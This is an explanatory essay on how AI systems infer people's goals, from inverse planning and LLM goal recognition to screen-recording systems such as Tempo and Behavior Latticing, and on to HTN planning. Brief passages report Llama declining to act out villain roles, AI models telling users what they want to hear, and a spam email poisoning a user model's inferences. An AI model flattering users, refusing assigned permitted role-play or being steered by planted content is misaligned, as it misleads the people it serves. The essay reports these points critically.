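The assistant learns almost nothing from Mara passing a pharmacy on her usual route to the gym. But if she drives ten minutes out of her way to the pharmacy every Thursday before the gym, she is probably getting something there, perhaps for her knee. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) presents a model of how people draw this kind of conclusion.

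One study used an invented warehouse in which a worker delivers items to a destination. Each job has one or more lists of items, and the worker follows one list per delivery. Workers may also pick up extra items that add no steps to the journey. A worker who picks up an item on the shortest route may therefore not need it, whereas one who leaves that route to fetch an item almost certainly does.

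The model applies the softmax rule to each stretch of the path between one subgoal and the next. Each step loses 2 points and β is 6, so a pointless step sideways, which also requires a step back, loses 4 points. The worker is therefore e²⁴ times, or more than ten billion times, more likely to go straight on than to make that detour. For someone this consistent, a single detour is almost proof of another subgoal. Mara sometimes misses her turning, so the assistant would need to see her make several detours before inferring one.

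The observer doesn't know how many lists a job has, and the model sets no upper limit. It uses a Dirichlet process, a statistical method in which each new path either shares a list with earlier paths or starts a new one. Lists that already explain many paths are more likely to gain another. If seven paths share one list, the model's settings give the eighth path only about a 0.2 per cent chance of coming from a new list, before taking into account what the path looks like. The model therefore adds a list only when the existing ones explain a path badly.

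Nakahashi and colleagues asked 29 adults to look at eight paths for each of 22 jobs and say how many lists there were and what was on them. In one job, the worker detoured to item 5 on every path but also picked up other things. The participants' answers and the model's probabilities both favoured a list containing only item 5. Across all jobs, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the share of participants who chose each list. The best alternative, which analysed each path separately, reached 0.644, and another, which assumed that the worker needed everything along the path, reached 0.495.

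The high correlation means that the model's inferences were similar to those of participants in a small world whose rules they had learned. Mara's life isn't limited to nine numbered items or governed by a rule about extras. But the advantage of analysing paths together probably still applies, because a detour she makes every week is hard to attribute to chance.

### Goals that change along the way

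The taxi and warehouse studies are now dated, but later work has kept their basic idea. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), from the same year as the warehouse study, found subtasks by looking for changes in movement that recur across demonstrations, such as the switch from pulling up to backing in when someone parks a car. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts hierarchical or multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning among the field's most notable recent advances. These methods assume that several hidden intentions produce a person's behaviour, and estimate a reward function for each. They are hard to fit because the observer has to work out both which intention was active at each moment and what each one was for, and each answer depends on the other.

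*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that lets the switch between intentions depend on everything that has happened so far. Some earlier methods predicted the next intention from the current one alone, and others used a short, fixed stretch of history. Both approaches lose information about things like tiredness and thirst, which build up over time. In one test, a simulated agent became more likely to abandon its destination each time it met a barrier. PRISM tracked this growing tendency to give up, even though it was not given the number of barriers.

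Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze, where they could get water at most once every 90 seconds. PRISM divided the mice's movements into three intentions, which the researchers recognised as seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than SWIRL, an earlier method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better). In recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control, PRISM found four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling.

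But PRISM doesn't determine how many intentions there are. On the robot data, the fit kept improving as the researchers went from two intentions to six, but with five or more the segments became too short to name, so they reported four. A split that improves prediction may not correspond to anything a person would call a goal. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the algorithm infer the number of patterns, and allows two patterns to share an aim and differ only in strategy. Mara's swimming and cycling might be two such patterns.

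Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people take the whole future into account. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets how far ahead they look vary with the situation. In data from 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task, the share of moments at which the model's top prediction matched the person's action rose from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent. In data from 47 people in a driving task, it rose from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent.

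Yet although Kim and colleagues' better model of how people plan made their next action easier to predict, the reward function it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. An assistant could likewise become good at predicting when Mara will go to the gym without understanding any better why she goes.

### Language models as observers

Language models contain a great deal of knowledge about what people do and why, which might make them good at inferring goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received a list of possible goals, about 14 on average, and some or all of the actions an agent had taken. It had to give each goal a probability.

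The researchers compared the models with a conventional program based on landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. To go swimming, for example, Mara has to get into some water. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks observed so far and picks the highest-scoring goal.

| Observer | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Goals tied for first place with 10% of actions |
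|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 |

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing ten times as many actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to combine the evidence. An assistant with the same weakness would decide early on that Mara goes to the gym to lose weight, because many people go for that reason, and would not change its answer after observing her for a year.

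GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, did less well with only 10 per cent of the actions than its score suggests, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and GPT-OSS named nearly five goals at a time. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 may also come simply from doing more working out, since it produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The researchers also required every model to give its probabilities before its explanation. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't establish an upper limit on what models can do.

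A second approach uses the language model to set up the problem and leaves the inference to a separate program. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash read a description and pictures of a scene and write a formal model of the world and the person in it. A Bayesian inverse-planning program then inferred the person's goals. In some of the tests, a player collected coloured keys in a maze to reach a gem. Under one set of written rules, a red key might open a red door, and under another, only doors of other colours, so the same movements could mean different things.

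The combined system matched human judgments more closely than language models reasoning alone, including OpenAI's o3. When the researchers kept the formal model but had the language model do the final inference, the match got worse. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model instead estimates how likely each action is under each goal, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. In both designs, a calculation outside the language model ensures that every new action affects the inference.

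Language models can also help when nobody has a complete list of goals. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot whose language model proposes dishes a person might be making, then adds or drops dishes as the person cooks. If someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the candidates might be fruit oatmeal and a parfait.

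In 967 simulated cooking sessions, a comparison system that used only the person's actions ranked the right dish first 49.8 per cent of the time. On average, it first guessed correctly 23 per cent of the way through a session but made its last wrong guess at 77 per cent, because many recipes share their early steps. Ghose and colleagues' system, which also used the person's stated preferences, ranked the right dish first 57.5 per cent of the time. Letting it ask roughly two questions per session helped more than adding preferences did, raising the figure to 75.2 per cent, or 78.9 per cent with a larger language model. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so a real cook's actions would probably reveal even less about the intended dish.

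### Different goals that fit the same behaviour

Observing Mara on evenings without her friend can show whether she goes for the exercise or the company, but some explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, where a planner is anything that turns wants into behaviour, however badly. It shows that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

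For Mara, the possibilities would include these:

- She likes her friend's company and usually chooses what serves her.
- She dislikes her friend's company and consistently chooses what works against her.
- She wants to do each particular thing she does, for its own sake, and never looks ahead.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.

The second possibility is easy to see in the softmax rule. For a single choice, changing the sign of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged, because (−β) × (−Q) = β × Q. Observing more evenings at the gym, with or without the friend, therefore could not distinguish the first possibility from the second.

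Preferring the simplest explanation would not necessarily rule out the last three, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. A program for someone who wants the opposite and plans backwards is only slightly longer than one for the sensible person, since it adds two reversals. The account in which Mara wants nothing may even be simpler than the true one, because it only has to reproduce her behaviour, whereas the true account also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

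They prove that the strange explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated, and support this with evidence that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. Whether or not the conjecture holds, an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would work against Mara.

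However, people infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible. One such assumption is that β is positive, which is enough to rule out the possibility that Mara always acts against her own goals. Few people would object to an assistant that assumed this.

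It is much harder to decide which of Mara's choices are mistakes. If she skips the gym after a long day, she may have wanted rest more than exercise, or she may have wanted the exercise but lacked the willpower. Studying how she plans when her goal is known can help. Cundy and Filan could do this with Wikispeedia because the records include each player's target. They set β and the number of routines using half of the games, then predicted targets in the other half. An assistant could look at how often Mara misses appointments that she clearly wants to keep. If she never misses the dentist but often misses the gym, lack of willpower is a less convincing explanation, though people may well find it easier to keep a dentist's appointment than to row for twenty minutes. What she says on reflection about the missed visits is also evidence, but the assistant needs some assumption about how far to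 trust that too.

### Too many possible routines

Allowing for routines makes the number of possible explanations grow exponentially. An observer can divide a journey of 20 steps into consecutive stretches in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways, before considering which routine produced each stretch. On a grid of 25 squares, a routine that assigns one of four directions to each square can take 4²⁵ forms, about a million billion. Cundy and Filan removed Wikispeedia games longer than 20 steps because they were too difficult to compute, and they say that their method for inferring unknown routines would not scale to the 150 routines the game seemed to need.

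Stronger assumptions make the problem manageable. When the taxi driver's routines were unknown, Cundy and Filan allowed at most three, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks, which leaves about 700 possible sets of routines. They suggest that good models of human behaviour could narrow the possibilities in realistic cases. Language models may be able to supply some of the knowledge of human behaviour this requires. But an observer who leaves out a routine that the person uses may explain its effects with a goal that the person doesn't have.

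Listing near-duplicate options also changes the probabilities that the softmax rule assigns. If Mara is indifferent between going to the gym and staying in, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If the modeller instead lists two nearly identical routines for getting to the gym, the total probability of going rises to two-thirds, although her preferences have not changed.

Better records can remove some of the guesswork. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people demonstrate a task by choosing from predefined routines, and the system records those routines directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from movements. Similarly, the entry "gym, 7 pm" in Mara's calendar names the activity. But the entry only shows what she planned, so the assistant would also need to know whether she went.

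### Means that look like ends

An observer who has found the right routines may still misunderstand what they are for. Each routine has a target, and someone who sees Mara reach it repeatedly may think she wants it for its own sake. Suppose she plays loud music before every session on the rowing machine. She would behave the same way at the gym whether she believes the music helps her row or just enjoys it and the gym is the only place where nobody complains.

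Methods that find a separate reward function for each stretch of behaviour do not show whether a goal is pursued for its own sake or as a means to another goal. PRISM produces the same kind of result for a mouse seeking water as for a robot arm grasping an object. Drinking meets one of the mouse's basic needs, while the person operating the arm presumably wants to grasp the object only in order to move it. Readers of Sheng and colleagues' paper can tell the difference because they already know about mice and robots.

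To tell whether an activity is a means or an end, the assistant can look at what happens when the higher goal goes away or the activity turns out not to serve it. If Mara gives up rowing for a month and still plays the music, she probably likes it for its own sake. If she stops playing it once she learns that it makes no difference to her rowing, it was probably a means. Neither test is conclusive, since a habit can outlast its purpose and people can come to love something that began as a means. The assistant can also look at what triggers a routine and what follows it. A trip to the pharmacy that happens only before the gym probably serves the gym visit, while one that happens every Thursday, gym or not, probably has its own purpose.

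Inference seems to get harder further up the hierarchy. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a simulated world. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems, which combined a moral outlook with an attitude to rules. Programs that saw only the characters' behaviour identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time (25 per cent by chance), but the belief system at most 34 per cent of the time (11 per cent by chance). A character who wants wealth keeps collecting things, whereas one who helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or want an ally.

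Part of this gap may arise because Llama tended to avoid playing villains. In one example, a character meant to be evil reported the abuse of prisoners to the authorities. The identification programs could not have recovered a belief system that Llama had failed to act out. The programs also did worse on characters played by other language models, so the exact figures apply only to this setting. The direction of the result is still unsurprising, because a broad value can lead to many actions, each of which could also serve other values. The assistant could probably tell from a few months of Mara's calendar that she is trying to fit exercise in around dinner, but it would have much less evidence about whether she does it for her daughter, for her looks or because of an illness in the family.

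## Language-model systems that map a person's long-term goals

In 2026, two research groups at Stanford University built systems that record people's screens for days and try to infer their long-term goals. Screens show far more than a calendar does, including the messages people write, the searches they make and the recipes they open but never cook. In both systems, a language model reads a description of what someone did and writes a reason for it in plain English. Neither uses the Bayesian calculations of inverse planning.

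### From screenshots to strivings

Tempo, a system by Sapkota and colleagues, sorts what people do into four levels. The top level consists of strivings, the ongoing pursuits that organise many activities over months or years.

Tempo takes screenshots while a person works, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash model transcribes them. From the transcripts, Tempo extracts operations, which are small events such as browsing YouTube for classical music. It then groups neighbouring operations with the same purpose into actions. For example, if someone messages a friend about a football match, searches for "Gareth Bale retirement" and reads Bale's Wikipedia page, Tempo groups these operations from three different applications into the single action of following up on a conversation about football.

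Activities are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive. Over several days, the paper's first author watched classical music performances, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo combined these into an activity about managing homesickness. It then grouped that activity with one about monitoring the family's health, under a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

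The model revises its work as it goes. It compares each proposed activity with the existing ones and chooses whether to match, revise, merge or add. After drafting the strivings, it reviews them using 21 checks. One check rules out goals the person could complete, such as "finish the quarterly report", because these are projects and not strivings. Another requires evidence that the person is acting on the goal.

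The evidence check could make Tempo miss goals that Mara has been neglecting, because a neglected goal leaves few traces on a screen. People often ask for help with such goals. If Mara has done nothing yet about being healthier, Tempo could leave out that goal even if it is the one she most wants help with.

Mara's self-description might put it back. Before recording starts, each user answers twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and recent changes, and about what matters most to them in areas such as work, relationships and health. The model receives these answers at every stage. Mara could mention her knee, which screenshots are unlikely to reveal. Sapkota and colleagues stress that the questions don't ask people to specify their goals, but they come close, since someone who says that what matters most about her health is keeping up with her daughter has more or less named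 a goal.

Users can also correct the result by rewording a striving or activity, moving an activity to a different striving, merging two entries, or removing a striving, an activity or an action. Tempo marks these edits and includes them in later prompts. Because a language model may ignore instructions, ordinary program code also blocks it from later relabeling, merging or deleting an entry the user has edited. If Tempo filed Mara's gym visits under losing weight, she could move them to a striving about friendship, and they would stay there until she moved them again.

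### Motives, goals and what people typically try to do

The lower three levels come from Activity Theory, which the Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leont'ev developed. According to *Activity Theory*, an introduction for interaction designers, a motive defines an activity, a conscious goal defines an action, and the conditions for reaching the goal define an operation. When Mara drives to the gym, getting there is her conscious goal, and changing gear is an operation. Her motive may be fitness or friendship. *What constitutes "an activity"?*, an essay on Leont'ev's theory, explains that an action's goal differs from the motive behind it, and that one action can belong to several activities. Tempo also allows this, so going to the gym could count towards both fitness and friendship.

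The levels in Activity Theory aren't fixed. An action becomes an operation once someone can do it automatically, and turns back into an action when something gets in the way. For example, a driver changes gear without thinking until the lever sticks. This resembles the shift to lower-level descriptions in action identification theory. Whether something is an action or an operation therefore depends on what the person is thinking about, which a screenshot doesn't show. Tempo has the model guess whether each operation was habitual or deliberate, but Tempo classifies events mostly by their size.

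Sapkota and colleagues added a fourth level, personal strivings, because Leont'ev's activities are tied to particular settings. They took the concept from the psychologist Robert Emmons, whose *Striving for the Sacred* (2005) defines personal strivings as "consciously accessible and personally meaningful objectives" that people pursue in daily life. The encyclopedia entry *Personal Strivings* describes them as what people are "typically trying to do".

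Under Emmons's definition, Mara has a good deal of authority over the result. If she thinks hard about a striving and still can't find it in herself, it isn't a striving, however well it fits the screenshots. But she doesn't need to have put it into words before. One participant in the Tempo study said some of its goals had been so far in the background that the participant had never explicitly thought or talked about them.

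### A week with fourteen people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly researchers and students, and 14 of them completed a week of recording with enough data to use. The median participant contributed 1,498 usable screenshots, which is only about three hours of active use by the researchers' estimate of roughly 500 screenshots per hour.

Three versions of Tempo ran on the same recordings: the full system, a version with the hierarchy but not the self-description, and a flat version that had neither and wrote strivings directly from its observations. Participants rated the results from −3 to 3 without knowing which version had produced them.

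| Average rating | Flat version | Hierarchy only | Hierarchy and self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual strivings | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| The whole set | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Whether the set reflects what matters to the person, beyond what they happen to do | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

After adjustment for the number of strivings each version produced and for repeated ratings by the same person, the self-description raised ratings of individual strivings by 0.290 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.026 to 0.571). The hierarchy made no clear difference to ratings of individual strivings, but it raised ratings of the whole set by 0.721 points (0.099 to 1.343). Adding the self-description did not reliably raise ratings of the set further.

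The benefit of the self-description is small and depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted averages differ by only 0.10. It was clearest when participants rated whether a striving captured something that currently mattered to them. They had already told the system what mattered to them, so part of the improvement may come from the system rewording their own answers.

The hierarchy had a larger effect, which is harder to explain that way because the version with only the hierarchy had no answers to repeat. One participant said the flat version's strivings felt more like things they just did, such as using a terminal or watching YouTube. But with 14 people, the true improvement could be anywhere from slight to more than a point. Sapkota and colleagues also didn't test a flat version with the self-description, so we don't know whether adding twelve good answers to the flat version would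 have worked as well as adding the hierarchy.

Participants then edited their strivings in two interfaces. One showed the activities and actions beneath each striving, and the other showed only screenshots. Participants rated their understanding of why the system had generated each goal at 2.14 with the first interface and 0.00 with the second. The two interfaces displayed strivings from different versions of Tempo, which may account for some of this large difference. The study ended after this session, so it didn't test whether a user's corrections improve the next week's inferences.

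Some of Tempo's mistakes came from participants' self-descriptions. "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer," one participant objected. Another thought Tempo relied too heavily on their answers when interpreting mundane actions. For example, if Mara wrote that she was concerned about her health, Tempo might treat a search for running shoes for her daughter as the start of a training plan.

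Tempo also merged unrelated activities that happened at about the same time, and gave too much weight to work, because most of what people do on a computer is work. Participants said relationships and health were central to their goals, but little of either appeared on screen. Mara, for example, is away from her laptop when she climbs the stairs, eats dinner and goes to the gym.

The recording changed how some participants behaved. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. How people act when they know they are being watched may reflect who they want to be, but an assistant that treated it as their normal behavior would overestimate how much they could do the following week.

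### Behaviour latticing

The second system looks for patterns across different parts of a person's life. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with factual observations from a day's screenshots. A language model groups these and writes an "insight" about the motivation behind each group. It then does the same with the insights from several days, to find which ones recur and which apply only to a particular situation.

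An observation can support several insights or none. Suppose the system observes that Mara declines a late meeting on Thursday, messages her friend about the gym, and moves another meeting so that she can be home by six. The declined meeting and the message suggest that she protects time with her friend, while the declined meeting and the rescheduled one suggest that she protects her evenings from work. A method that put each observation in only one group would have to count the declined meeting as evidence for only one of these insights.

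Zhao and colleagues compared the insights with statements from General User Models, an earlier system that also learns about people from their screens. A typical statement from the earlier system was that a participant used a particular timer website during his work sessions. The corresponding insight was that his productivity tools were a sign that he intended to work, but didn't always determine what he did.

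Nine people, all computer science students or research assistants, gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the insights much higher for depth, meaning that a statement revealed something important about who they were (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues report that the insights gained depth without sacrificing accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on one test (p = 0.08) but was on another (p = 0.04). We would also expect some loss of accuracy, since a guess about someone's motives can be wrong in more ways than a report of which website they visited.

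One participant was told that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed but didn't see the tension as a problem, and asked, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The model's instructions may encourage such readings, because they call for at least three insights per session and recommend looking for contradictions. Under the same instructions, a model could easily interpret Mara's family dinners as a threat to her career.

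### Acting on an insight

Zhao and colleagues also built an agent called Dawn, which uses the insights to decide how to help. Twelve other people recorded their screens for at least four days. Dawn drew its insights from the first three days and identified the participants' tasks from the last day. For each task, it proposed actions based on the two most relevant insights, while a comparison agent used only information about the task. When one participant was preparing a research presentation, the comparison agent offered to create an outline. Dawn offered to simulate questions from her PhD committee, because it had inferred that she used AI partly as a substitute for a mentor.

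Participants rated 140 proposed actions on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals scored higher than the other agent's for addressing underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and both agents' proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. When agents attempted some of the actions, they completed 72 per cent of them, and participants rated the quality of the work as mediocre.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from understanding the individual. Practice questions and work broken into small steps would probably suit most students. If Zhao and colleagues had also tested Dawn with insights about a different participant, they could have separated the benefit of knowing the particular person from the benefit of thinking about people's needs in general.

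| | Tempo | Behaviour latticing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four levels with fixed definitions | Observations and two layers of insights, with more layers possible |
| Basis for grouping | A shared purpose or motive | Recurring patterns, tensions and contradictions |
| Evidence in the studies | Screenshots and twelve written answers | Screenshots |
| What users can correct | Strivings, activities and actions | Nothing in the lattice, though they can give the agent more information before it acts |

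The two systems also differ in what they describe: one system's strivings are what a person is pursuing, while many of the other's insights are about how a person works or hinders their own progress, such as by putting off important applications until the deadline. Mara's assistant needs her goal of keeping up with her daughter, and it would also help to have the insight that she makes ambitious plans late at night and abandons them by morning. But she should be able to correct the insight as easily as the goal, because an agent that wrongly treats her as undisciplined could plan badly for her even if it has the right goal.

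### What "that is me" shows

Many participants recognised themselves in the results. "How the hell did it even know this," said one Tempo user about a striving that described their sense of purpose. A participant in the Dawn study thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of its insights.

People also accept vague statements that would fit almost anyone as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about their future investing behaviour and attributed some of them to an AI system. Their statistical model estimated a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7 for positive predictions attributed to AI. People who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points lower on average, so flattery seems to make predictions more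 convincing.

Flattery is a less convincing explanation for the success of behaviour latticing, because many of its insights were unflattering. But a criticism can also be vague enough to fit most people in a group. Most participants in these studies were students or researchers, and nearly every doctoral student sometimes avoids difficult work by doing something easier.

Some of Tempo's strivings were too specific to fit most people, such as turning a particular startup into a working business. But a specific description of what someone does can still include a guess about why. Tempo wrote that another participant was developing games to establish a professional identity beyond his studies. His screen would show the game development, but he might be doing it for fun. If he recognises the activity, he may also accept the stated motive.

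Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge the Barnum effect and the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. They report that several participants found strivings validating and so accepted them without checking the evidence. Showing people the evidence gives them a chance to disagree, but only if they look at it.

A stronger test would mix Mara's strivings with those of another office worker who has a child and ask her to pick out her own. Neither Stanford group did this. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) came closer. Its system infers which values people express in their chats with different friends, relatives and colleagues. Before seeing any results that could influence them, 18 participants recorded how they thought these values differed between their relationships. Their answers agreed with the system's inferences more often than chance.

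Koo and colleagues also tested whether the inferred values could identify which relationship a new conversation came from. The odds of a correct match were twice those of guessing. With four relationships to choose from, that would mean matching correctly about 40 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. The profiles therefore contain some real information, but not much, and they describe the values people express in conversation, not their long-term goals.

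In a similar test, Mara would write down what she is trying to do before she sees the system's version. The system could also predict what she will do in future situations, such as whether she will choose a free evening class or dinner at home. Her list would still be an imperfect standard, because it would probably be incomplete. She might also reject a striving today and recognise it next year.

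A few days of data are also very little evidence about goals that last for months. One participant in the Dawn study said that several insights were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. If Tempo recorded Mara only in the last week of the financial year, it might conclude that her job was the most important thing in her life. Better language models may read the screenshots more accurately, but the screenshots would still cover only that week.

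### Goals as an explicit layer

Tempo and Dawn each keep their own record of the user. Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft want a separate, permanent record of a person's goals that different AI systems could consult and the person could edit. They focus on work but suggest the idea could extend to areas such as health.

They propose organising each goal around seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. For Mara, the "what" might be climbing the stairs without stopping, the "why" keeping up with her daughter, and the "how" lunchtime walks. "Who else" would include the friend she trains with, and "when" could record that evenings are for dinner. An empty field would mark something the assistant might need to ask about. Each entry would also record whether Mara wrote it or the system proposed it, and whether she is still pursuing the goal.

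Their argument for this layer starts from how people now work with AI. Users have to explain their purposes repeatedly, and agents can drift from the original aim during long interactions. If a request is linked to the goal it serves, the system can detect when completing the request would work against that goal. The layer would also let researchers judge AI assistance by whether it advances what people care about, not only by its output or the time it saves.

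Even if a capable model could read Mara's whole history each time, a separate record is useful mainly because it lets her see and correct the model's interpretation. The Tempo participants understood the system's reasoning much better when they could see the steps behind each striving. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies the ways AI systems represent what users want, finds that systems rarely combine inferences from behaviour with a lasting record that users can inspect and revise.

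Molinaro and colleagues propose a system but do not test it, and they point out several difficulties. Most of the evidence concerns the past, whereas goals concern the future, so a system could explain everything Mara did last month and still fail to identify what she wants next. The record of her goals would also go out of date. Asking her to approve every change would be tiresome, but updating the record without her could fill it with goals she never had. An agent with an accurate record can also fail to act on it.

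Writing goals down could also make them more definite than they should be. Molinaro and colleagues note that exploratory work such as research may need goals that stay provisional. Mara is still working out what being healthier means to her, so a blank field might sometimes be accurate. Molinaro and colleagues favour having AI suggest goals for people to revise and endorse, partly because people may feel less ownership of goals written by AI.

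### Who else can read the map

A useful map of someone's goals is also sensitive. One screenshot might show that Mara looked up a knee specialist, but a map could connect this with her worries about ageing, her marriage and her plans to change jobs. Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting such a map as carefully as a password or other credential. An attacker might also try to alter the map. Researchers showed in earlier work on General User Models that a spam email could change what the system inferred about its user.

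Tempo stores its screenshots and inferences on the user's computer but sends material to Google's cloud for the language model to process. First, a program on the computer deletes screenshots that contain information such as card numbers or health record identifiers. Another check estimates whether the user would normally share the information. This check is based on the user's habits, so it doesn't show whether Mara's friend, whose messages also appear on the screen, would agree to share them. Sapkota and colleagues did not measure how much these filters removed.

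Keeping the processing on the user's machine would reduce some of these risks. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a newer assistant whose screen-monitoring model can run on a single desktop machine. Coco infers what the user is doing and learns when to offer help. In a week-long study with ten people, its score for choosing the right moments rose from 0.199 to 0.515, where 1 would be perfect. Coco doesn't try to build a hierarchy of life goals, and it learns mainly from which offers people accept. Mara might accept every offer to finish her work faster and still wish, on reflection, that something had prompted her to go for a walk.

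Local processing also wouldn't hide everything, because an assistant has to act on the information it has about Mara, and its choices can reveal some of it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method for inferring what a personalised agent has stored about its user from the agent's choices.

The risks are greater at work, where an employer may own both the computer and the goal layer. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a tool meant to help people pursue their goals could be used to monitor those people or to decide what they should pursue. They argue that not every goal should be visible to every manager or AI system, and that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically have the same standing as one the person has endorsed.

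Suppose Mara's work laptop records that she has started leaving at half past five and has been reading about part-time jobs. Her assistant might correctly infer that she wants more evenings with her family, record that goal, and plan her exercise around dinner. Her manager might read the same entry as a sign that she is about to resign. Marking it as private would protect her only if her employer couldn't override the setting.

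## Breaking a goal down into a plan

Suppose Mara has confirmed that she wants to improve her aerobic fitness so she can keep up with her daughter on the stairs. The assistant still has to work out what she should do on Monday. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have automated this kind of work with hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner starts with a broad task and keeps replacing it with smaller ones until each is a step someone can carry out directly.

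### Tasks and methods

A primitive task is an action that someone can carry out directly, such as adding an entry to a calendar. "Improve aerobic fitness" is a compound task, because nobody can do it without first deciding how. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a method as a compound task, a set of preconditions and a task network. The preconditions must hold before the planner may use the method, and the task network lists the subtasks and any constraints on their order. The planner decomposes a compound task by replacing it in the plan with the method's subtasks.

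Suppose the assistant's planner has these methods, and treats choosing a route and walking it as primitive:

| Compound task | Method | Preconditions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve aerobic fitness | Evening walks | Mara can walk for half an hour | Find an evening hour, choose a route from home, walk it |
| Improve aerobic fitness | Lunchtime walks | Mara can walk for half an hour and has a lunch break | Reserve lunch breaks, choose a route from the office, walk it |
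| Find an evening hour | Use a free hour | An hour between work and bedtime is free | Add the walk to the calendar |
| Reserve lunch breaks | Use clear days | At least four workdays have no lunchtime meeting | Add the walks to the calendar |

Mara meets the preconditions of both methods for improving her fitness, and the planner tries evening walks because they come first. It then needs to find a free evening hour. On evenings when Mara isn't at the gym, the family dinner fills her one free hour, so the only method for finding an hour doesn't apply. Choosing a different route wouldn't help. The planner has to backtrack, undoing the choice of evening walks and returning to "improve aerobic fitness". It then tries lunchtime walks, finds four workdays without meetings, and produces a plan made entirely of primitive tasks.

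*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes planners that try several methods to see which gives the best result, instead of taking the first one that fits. Mara's planner could compare lunchtime walks with swimming if someone had written a method for swimming. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that writing methods takes a lot of time, which is why some researchers have tried to learn them from data.

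The planner never checks whether Mara gets fitter. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that other kinds of planning search for actions that lead to a goal state, whereas HTN planning searches for actions that accomplish the tasks it was given. Whoever wrote the methods assumed that walking improves fitness. If they had written a method that involved only reading an article about exercise every morning, the planner would have scheduled the reading. Similarly, it kept the family dinner only because the calendar showed that hour as taken.

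### When a rough plan is sure to work out

The planner wasted little time on evening walks because it found the problem at the first subtask. If it had started with the route, it might have compared a dozen routes before finding that Mara had no time to walk any of them. Planning would be much more efficient if every plan that looked sound at an abstract level were sure to work once broken down into concrete actions.

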